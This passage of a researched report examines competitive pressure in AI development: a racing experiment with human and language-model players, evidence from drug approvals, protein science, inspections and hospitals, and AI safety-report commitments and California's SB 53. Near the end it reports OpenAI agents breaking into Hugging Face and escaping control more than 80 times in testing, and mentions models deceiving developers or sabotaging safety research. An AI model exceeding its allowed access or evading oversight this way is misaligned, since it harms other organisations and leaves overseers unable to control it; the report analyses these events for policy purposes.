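where *β* measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. When *β* is 2, a difference of 10 units makes switching almost certain. Always Unsafe is then the most common strategy with a 10% cap, Conditionally Antisocial Safe with a 60% cap, and Conditionally Safe with a 90% cap.

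Always Safe does badly because it is easy to beat. In a nine-round race with a 90% cap, a rival can choose Unsafe once and Safe afterwards, win by half a step and face only a 10% risk of a setback. The rival then earns 99.4 on average, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout.

Conditionally Safe does well with a 90% cap partly because the loser of the race doesn't risk a setback. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player using this strategy earns 0.6 in the first round and 2 in each of the next eight, or 16.6 in total, and finishes half a step behind. A player who matched the rival from the start would tie and earn only 6.8 on average.

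Pham and colleagues calculate that, at this value of *β*, the model predicts Unsafe choices 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of the time as the cap rises from 10% to 90%, while people chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer fit by setting *β* to 0.01 and having players pick a random strategy 5% of the time. With *β* this low, a difference of 10 units raises the chance of switching only from 50% to 52.5%. The closer fit comes largely from adding randomness, so it is weak evidence that people used these four strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the strategies after analysing the data, so the fit is not an independent test.

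### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI language models play the race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

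Some of the models responded to risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round with the 10% cap and almost never with the 90% cap. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 100%, 72% and 54% of the time as the cap rose. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time at every cap.

People also behaved in more varied ways than any one AI model. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 sequences of play into 11 common patterns, leaving out about 13% that fitted none. People showed all 11 patterns, but Claude Opus 5 showed only two. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but reacted differently to its rival. The rival's last choice accounted for 48% of the predictive weight in the program trained on people's choices, but only 7% in the program trained on GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

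Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. These figures can't isolate the effect of having more rivals, because the payoffs also changed with the number of companies. If everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 per round with two companies, earns nothing with four and loses 0.2 with five.

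GPT-5-nano's behaviour in these larger races fitted the idea that companies take more risks when they fall behind. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, the model chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). In two-player races, changing that description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

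The models may also not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a detailed test only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The human players had to pass a comprehension test before they could play.

The result therefore depends largely on the choice of AI model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports similar differences between providers. Simulations with language models can help researchers find weaknesses in a game's design before they pay people to play it, but they cannot replace the human experiment, let alone evidence about companies.

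### What carries over to companies

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure, but they varied only the cap on risk, so their experiment cannot show whether competition leads people to take risks. To test that, an experimenter could have some pairs race for the prize and give each member of the other pairs 50 units whatever their progress. If the racing pairs chose Unsafe more often, the prize would be the likely reason. According to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the wider project also set out to test penalties, rewards and safety agreements, but this experiment includes none of them.

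The players' response to their rival's choices is the result most likely to apply to AI companies, since the economic models also give companies reasons to respond to each other. But the players saw after every round whether their rival had chosen Safe or Unsafe. An AI company sees when a rival releases a model and may never learn which tests the rival skipped. It might respond to a fast release as if the rival had skipped safety work, even if the rival had finished it. If companies do copy each other, better information about completed tests could encourage more safety work, while news of skipped tests could discourage it.

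The risk in the game also differs from the risk from an AI model. In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, and only if that player wins or ties. A real company that comes second can still release a dangerous model. It may also have less reason to be careful than a player who bears the whole risk, because of the hazard externality that Gan describes. But people may take more care when their choices could hurt somebody else, so the experiment might overstate or understate how much risk they would take if the risk were shared.

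Research on shared risk uses a different game, in which a group has to put enough money into a common pool to avoid a possible disaster. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) note in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that human groups reach the target mostly when the risk is high, so people's weak response to risk in the race may not extend to dangers that a whole group faces. The researchers also had five language models play the game, and four of them contributed about the same amount at every level of risk above zero.

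The participants were not executives. Their average age was 28, the prize was worth £2, and the instructions described a race for "technological supremacy" without mentioning AI. Experience can affect how people play such games. *Experientia docet* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2008) found that professional players came very close to equilibrium in a game with the same structure as a situation they faced in their work, while college students did not. That game was zero-sum, meaning one player's gain was the other's loss, so the result doesn't show how executives would play this race. Executives might calculate the risks better than the participants did, or be more used to matching a competitor.

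A company also makes decisions differently from a person with two minutes to choose. Its testers, lawyers and directors can argue over a release for weeks, and it can run part of a test or delay one product while releasing another. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *lab truth and real world* explains that critics of laboratory experiments consider the numerical results hard to transfer to the real world. The odds ratio of 1.8 therefore doesn't estimate how much more likely an AI company is to skip a test after a rival does. Estimating that would require records of what companies did when a rival was close, and researchers have such records for some other industries.

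## Drug approvals, protein structures and vehicle inspections under pressure

AI companies release too few models for researchers to compare hurried launches with unhurried ones, and nobody can rerun a launch without competitors. Other fields have better records because drug regulators, protein scientists, vehicle inspectors, factory auditors and hospitals repeat similar work many times, under pressure that varies by month or place. Work done under more pressure was usually worse, but the evidence that pressure was the cause is much stronger in some fields than in others.

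### Drug reviews before a legal deadline

A company can sell a new drug in the United States only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In the two decades before 1992, the agency had no time limit for its reviews. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which lets the FDA charge drug companies fees and in return holds it to deadlines. The deadline is six months for "priority" drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others.

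In *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label. In their first figures, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, versus 3% of the others.

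The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had missed four or five black box warnings, but said others were missing from the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 of 15% for the 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% for the 226 others.

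The correction lowers the risk near a deadline from almost five times as high to three times as high. The percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few cases could change the result substantially. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 18 percentage points. If five of the 13 drugs had turned out to be safe, chance alone could easily have produced the remaining gap.

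A drug that the FDA approves in the tenth month has had more review time than one it approves in the sixth, so the result can't simply mean that shorter reviews miss more problems. Reviewers may rush the last stage to meet the deadline. But difficult drugs also take longer to review, so more of them come close to the deadline, and they may cause more harm even if reviewers don't rush. Drugs approved after the deadline could help separate these explanations. If difficulty were the cause, they should have at least as many problems as drugs approved just before the deadline.

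Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. They again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more problems later. Based on evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, they suspected that reviewers cut short the final discussions, when the agency settles a drug's label and how to manage its risks. They explain that an agency might accept this because Congress sees a missed deadline at once and can cut the agency's funding, while a poor decision may take years to come to light.

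FDA staff dispute the link with safety. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and left out other obvious factors that could explain the link. After they corrected the data and added such factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 200 drugs, of which 11 later left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the study found that closeness to the deadline predicted neither outcome.

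The critics work for the agency whose decisions are in question, but Carpenter accepted some of their corrections. The 2017 study included at most about 40 safety events, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The rush of approvals before deadlines is therefore better established than the harm from it.

### Approvals in December

Comparing December with other months gives cleaner evidence, because the time of year has little to do with how hard a drug is to review. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 15% of US approvals come in December, about twice the average for other months. Across the European Union, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea, December's share is 21%. Approvals also surge in the week before Thanksgiving only in the US, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

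No formal target explains the December surge in drug approvals. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, and the surge occurs in all the countries studied, even though their review deadlines differ. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs approved for the same diseases in other months of the same years. The evidence is stronger for the EU than for the US, where the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. When December's share of the year's US approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reported adverse effects.

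The difference remained when Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the size of each drug's US market, since drugs that more people take produce more reports. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others, which counts against the idea that regulators save difficult cases for the end of the year.

Drug companies are unlikely to have caused the December pattern by timing their applications to get a lenient review. Cohen and colleagues worked out when each US drug would have received its decision if the FDA had acted exactly on time, and drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than others. This also complicates the main result, because if every December review were careless, drugs due in December should have had more adverse effects too. The evidence fits better with harm from drugs that reviewers moved into December from other months.

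Cohen and colleagues estimate that these hurried reviews lead to at least 1,400 deaths a year in the US and EU. Regulators there approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug approved in another month has about 1,200 reported adverse effects. An extra 20% for the December drugs comes to roughly 18,500 reports, and 7.6% of US reports involve a death. The estimate is only a rough guide to scale, because it treats every extra report as a result of hasty review and leaves out patients whom the drugs helped sooner.

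No competitor was pressing the reviewers to finish by the holidays, so a date that matters to the people doing the work may be enough to hurry them. This is relevant to GPT-4o because OpenAI's leaders set its launch date before the tests began.

### Racing to publish a protein's structure

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public database. Hill and Stein (2025) used it in *Race to the Bottom* to study scientists who race to publish first. Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that the database has two unusual advantages. It rates each structure on standard measures, such as its resolution and how well it matches the experimental data. Scientists also report when they collected that data, so researchers can tell how many teams were working on the same protein at once.

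In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who keeps working improves the structure but risks losing the race. Suppose that the value of a structure grows with the square root of the months spent on it, and that a scientist whose rival publishes first gets nothing. If the chance of losing the race is *λ* each month, the scientist does best to publish after

1 / (2*λ*) months.

With a 2% monthly risk, that is 25 months. If more rivals raise the risk to 5%, it falls to 10 months, and the structure is worth 63% as much.

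In this example, doubling the value of every structure would not change the best time to publish, because it would double both the gain from more work and the loss from being beaten by a rival. Structures of promising proteins would be lower in quality because those proteins attract more teams. Hill and Stein's data fit this prediction. Proteins with more scientific potential drew more competition, and scientists finished their structures faster and at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimated the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the database opened in 1971.

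Important proteins may also be harder to study, which could explain the pattern. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. Many of them worked for large structural genomics projects, which aim to map many proteins rather than win particular races. If difficulty alone explained the pattern, it should have been just as strong in these scientists' work, but it was weaker.

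This comparison makes competition a likely cause, but it isn't a randomised experiment, and the two groups may differ in their equipment, experience or choice of proteins. Finishing a structure faster also has some value, since other researchers can start using it sooner.

Scientists lose less by coming second than the example assumes. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), another study of the same database, found that teams who lost a race received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. If the winner's paper gets 100 citations, the loser's gets 79, so the winner has about 56% of the total. Scientists may also care about prestige, jobs and grants, but a prize can evidently affect quality even if the winner doesn't get all of it.

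### Inspectors and auditors whom the customer chooses

Drivers usually want their cars to pass emissions tests, even if the cars pollute too much, so competition for customers can make inspectors more lenient. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, tested this with 28 million vehicle tests from more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a stronger financial incentive to pass cars that should have failed.

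Areas with many testing stations might have newer or better-kept cars, but another study by two of the same researchers makes leniency more plausible. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder looked at readings around the legal limit. Honest testing should produce about as many readings just above the limit as just below it, but they found a sudden drop in the number just above it. When a state tightened its standard, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Some owners may have made repairs in advance, but it is unlikely that so many cars became cleaner just as the rule changed.

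Pierce and Snyder's result shows that inspectors manipulated tests, but not how much of the manipulation came from competition. The evidence on competition comes from comparing facilities with more and fewer rivals. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* also argues that the problem is worse where rules restrict price competition. An inspector who can't offer a lower price has fewer honest ways to attract customers.

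A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed auditors' incentives. The state required industrial plants to have their pollution audited, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors under this system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements found that 59% did.

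Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some plants to a different audit system for two years. They chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Plants were assigned to the system at random, so differences between them can't easily explain the result. This is the strongest causal evidence in any of these fields.

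Duflo and colleagues showed that several changes worked in combination, but it is unclear how much a government would achieve by paying auditors from a central fund without checking their work. Auditors and plants might also find new ways to collude if the system lasted longer than two years.

### Hospitals that patients could compare

Competition can also improve quality. In 2006, England's National Health Service began letting patients choose between hospitals for planned treatment. It paid a fixed price for each type of case, so hospitals couldn't compete on price, and it published information on their performance.

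Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared hospitals with many rivals nearby to hospitals with few, before and after the reform. Death rates fell more where hospitals could compete, and hospitals did not spend more. Market concentration is high when one hospital treats most of an area's patients. A 10% fall in concentration cut deaths within 30 days of a heart attack by roughly 3%.

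Critics objected that heart attack patients don't choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them there. The researchers used heart attack deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality, partly because a hospital can't easily avoid the sickest emergency patients. Their argument therefore holds only if competition for planned operations improved management or care throughout the hospital. City hospitals, which tend to have more rivals, might also have adopted new heart treatments sooner.

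An earlier reform in the same health service had the opposite result. In the 1990s, English hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and family doctors, who could see prices and waiting times but not death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that waiting times fell in the more competitive areas while deaths after heart attacks rose. Hospitals seem to have shortened waiting times by letting care worsen in ways their buyers couldn't see.

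The later reform also fixed prices, so better information may not explain the whole difference. Making quality visible is also not enough if people don't reward it. The Protein Data Bank publishes quality measures for every structure, yet competition still lowered quality because scientists give extra credit to whoever publishes first. Drivers can see which vehicle inspectors are lenient, and some prefer them.

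### Which results carry over to AI releases

The fields differ in ways that affect how far their results apply to AI companies.

| Field | What others can easily see | Who chooses the checker | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews | The approval date, with side effects emerging later | The law | Patients |
| Protein structures | Who published first, and measures of quality | The scientists check their own work | Other scientists |
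| Vehicle tests | Whether the car passed | The driver | People who breathe the exhaust |
| Gujarat audits before the trial | The auditor's report | The plant | People near the plant |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Waiting times and published performance data | The health service | Patients |

Customers can compare the price, speed and ability of AI models within days of a release, but they find it much harder to tell whether a company gave its testers enough time. The quality of heart attack care in the 1990s was similarly hard to see. Competition would therefore tend to improve price, speed and ability before safety. Published test results could help if customers valued safety, though customers who find safeguards a nuisance might use the results to choose models with weaker ones, much as a driver might look for a lenient vehicle inspector.

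Public results also have to be comparable. English hospitals reported on the same kinds of patients, while AI companies choose many of their own tests. If a public ranking covered only some tests, a company could improve its scores on those and spend less on the others, much as hospitals once focused on waiting times.

The FDA can't move its legal deadlines, but an AI company can usually move a launch date, so it should find it easier to finish a late test. Deadlines help procrastinators start, but the December approvals suggest that even an informal one can make people hurry. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators hold back drugs they approve in a busy period and review them again a few weeks later. An AI company could do something similar with models that pass their tests in the last days before a launch, though unlike the FDA, it would lose sales by waiting.

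Who chooses the inspector seems to matter more than who pays for the inspection. According to KFF Health News, fees from drug companies covered about half of the FDA's spending on new drug reviews in 2008, but a company that disliked the agency's decision couldn't take its drug to another regulator. A driver, by contrast, can take a car to a different inspection station. AI companies also choose their outside testers, and a tester that publishes harsh conclusions may lose access to the next model, even if it never accepts a fee. Whether audit requirements for AI developers produce honest reports could therefore depend on who selects the auditor and whether anyone repeats the tests.

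Most of the harm from a lenient vehicle test falls on strangers, so neither the driver nor the inspector has much reason to object. An AI lab's customers would be similarly indifferent to a model that mainly endangered other people, but they have more reason to demand careful testing when a fault would hurt them. Competition is therefore more likely to make labs protect customers' data reliably than to make them test thoroughly whether their models can help people build biological weapons.

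## Safety reports that companies promised and California then required

Customers can reward careful testing only if a company publishes its results, and results that appear weeks after a release come too late for the first users. In 2023 AI companies promised to report on the safety of their new models. In 2025 Google and xAI each released a leading model weeks before publishing its safety results. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish safety results by the day of release and to follow their own safety frameworks.

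### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more joined over the next year. The companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases", covering their safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The promise applied to models more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023, and the companies intended to keep it until regulation covered the same issues.

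Sixteen companies, including Google and xAI, made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models at several stages, including before deployment. They also agreed to "provide public transparency" about how they did so, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

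The White House commitments call for a report on each release but don't say when it is due. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 AI summit in France but set no date for reports on individual models. Publishing on release day was a custom, which OpenAI followed with GPT-4 in March 2023 but broke with GPT-4o, whose system card came out 12 weeks after the model. A company that published late could therefore claim to have kept its word, even though its first users had no report to read.

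### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Developers and paying subscribers could use it immediately, and Google opened it to free users within days.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". She said Google used such releases to collect feedback before a full launch and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already tested the model for safety and had people attack it to find faults.

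The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long, gave few details about dangerous abilities and did not mention Google's safety framework. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called it "meager" and a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. Google published more over the following weeks. In a technical report that June, it wrote that the model had reached none of the framework's critical levels but had set off an early warning for cyberattacks, meaning that a later version might soon reach one. That result may be for a newer version than the one people were using in March.

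In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, replied that it was keeping them and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including some by outside testers.

The label "experimental" is a poor defence under the White House wording, which covers public releases and makes no exception for unfinished ones. Google's better defence is that the wording set no deadline and the company did eventually publish a report. Whatever the wording meant, the label affects incentives, because a company that can call a model experimental while the general public uses it can win customers before it publishes a report.

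### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published no safety report with it. xAI had not joined the White House commitments, so only the Seoul ones applied. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Both worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged.

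Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had run evaluations for dangerous capabilities. xAI did not publish the results until its model card of 20 August, six weeks after the release. The card covered harmful requests, deception, and knowledge useful for weapons or hacking. Grok 4 scored about 60% on a practical virology test, where human experts score about 22%. That score makes it important that xAI's filters, which are meant to block help with biological and chemical weapons, work well, but outsiders had no published account of their performance during those six weeks.

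A company that has not published a safety report may still have tested its model. Google had said that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and no evidence contradicts this. For Grok 4, an adviser's statement and a later set of results don't show how much of the testing xAI had finished by 9 July. Both companies postponed publication, but it is not known whether either also postponed tests or whether a rival's plans influenced their decisions.

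### Scoring companies on their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. A company with excellent security would also score zero if it published nothing about it. The scores therefore measure how far outsiders could confirm that companies kept their promises, and outsiders couldn't do so for about half of what was promised. The commitments also fit some of the companies badly, since the group ranges from OpenAI to Adobe and Palantir.

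Together, the study and OpenAI's late GPT-4o card show that a company can publish more than its competitors overall and still publish an important report after customers have started using the model.

### What California requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's obligations depend on the size of both the model and the company (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

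A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

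The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. So a large developer could leave its tests for biased answers or for harm to vulnerable users out of the report.

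The delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have broken the law. Under the law, a model is deployed when a company makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have argued that collecting feedback is a kind of evaluation, but that argument would be hard to defend for a model in a free consumer app. For Grok 4, a card published on 20 August would have been six weeks late if the model was above the computing threshold. But if xAI and its affiliates had fallen below the revenue threshold, xAI would have had to publish only the basic facts and could have kept the virology result private.

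SB 53 also requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, and the safeguards that follow from them;
- how it reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
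- its use of outside evaluators;
- how it protects unreleased weights;
- how it handles the risks of using its models internally.

Every large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

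The Attorney General enforces these duties. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and private parties can't sue over a breach. Even for a company that barely exceeds the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 18 hours of revenue. In the first section's invented example, a week's delay cost $20 million, so a company that considered only the fine would rather pay it than wait. Waiting could be cheaper only if the company also counted bad publicity, legal work or the risk of a stricter law.

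Regulators also have to find out about a breach. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a violation to the Attorney General, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only some staff, but they may matter more than the fine, because sometimes only the people who ran the tests can tell that a system card is incomplete.

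Outside audits, which SB 1047 required and SB 53 does not, would have been another way to check. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that SB 53's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, predicted that audits could return under the next governor. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the law's weakening to tech industry lobbying. In an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislative staff described the bill as "very light-touch" and based on transparency.

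That light touch was partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices while the state collects evidence and checks their claims. The arrangement depends on those checks, and a dispute over one of OpenAI's models soon showed how hard checking could be.

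### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. The safeguards it listed were safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement supported by threat intelligence. Most of these address misuse by people.

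The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken the new law. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against misalignment once a model reached High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. Those safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group did not dispute that OpenAI had published a report on time.

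OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the system card it published with the model, where it explained that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It was confident it had complied with SB 53.

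The two readings can be set out as rules:

| Reading | When the misalignment safeguards become due | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | The model is High in cybersecurity | Due before release |
| OpenAI | The model is High in cybersecurity and has long-range autonomy | Not due, if OpenAI's judgement of its autonomy was right |

Under OpenAI's reading, the outcome depends on an ability the company had no definitive way to measure. Even if a court accepted that reading, someone would still have to judge whether the indirect tests were good enough. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, rejected the reading and said he saw no ambiguity in the documents.

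OpenAI has a partial defense. None of its earlier models had reached High in cybersecurity, so the sentence had never mattered, and companies often discover that a rule is unclear when they first apply it. A safeguard against a model that pursues its own plans for days may also be pointless for a model that can't. But OpenAI wrote the sentence, and it published the narrower reading along with the first release that benefited from it. It could have amended the framework before the release and explained why.

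SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, with an exception for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The exception does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. If OpenAI sincerely misread its own rule, it might have a defence against a charge of misleading the public but not against a charge of failing to follow the framework. A court would first have to decide what the ambiguous sentence required. It might also have to decide whether the note in the system card clarified the framework or changed it, because a material change requires the developer to publish a new version with a justification.

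The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny at the time that it was investigating the allegation, and it has announced no finding or penalty over the release. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project concludes more broadly that companies write the standards others use to judge them.

A second dispute followed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model seemed to have already reached the Critical cyber threshold, at which safeguards are required even during development. SB 53 covers models that a company uses internally. But as in the first dispute, whether OpenAI had complied depended on how to apply a definition that OpenAI had written.

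### A break-in that the law did not cover

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, the kind of event many people expected an AI safety law to address. This is largely because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. A company must report an incident if stolen weights or a loss of control cause death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. When agents break into another company's database, the incident may meet none of these conditions.

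OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI was already paying for more monitoring by then, and the rule would bind its rivals too, so it had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to support the change.

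On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that they had escaped and failed to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

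The state brought its two claims under older, more general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It argues that OpenAI misled the public by describing safeguards and oversight it did not have. A published safety promise can therefore create legal risk even where SB 53 does not apply, because a company's false claims about its safety may count as ordinary deception.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. It also wants injunctions, which could cost OpenAI far more if they required it to change how it tests models. Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state has not yet had to prove this allegation at trial.

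OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had investigated the incidents openly (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The complaint concerns testing inside the company, so it would not settle whether OpenAI was required to add more safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex before release.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act regulates the safety work itself more than California's law does. Since 2 August 2025, a company that places a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market has had to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The company must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. For models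 that were on the market before 2 August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

A company can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice, which also sets the 20-day benchmark for outside testing. Under the code, a company writes a safety framework and gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The company must publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. European customers may therefore learn less than the public in California does, even though the AI Office may learn more.

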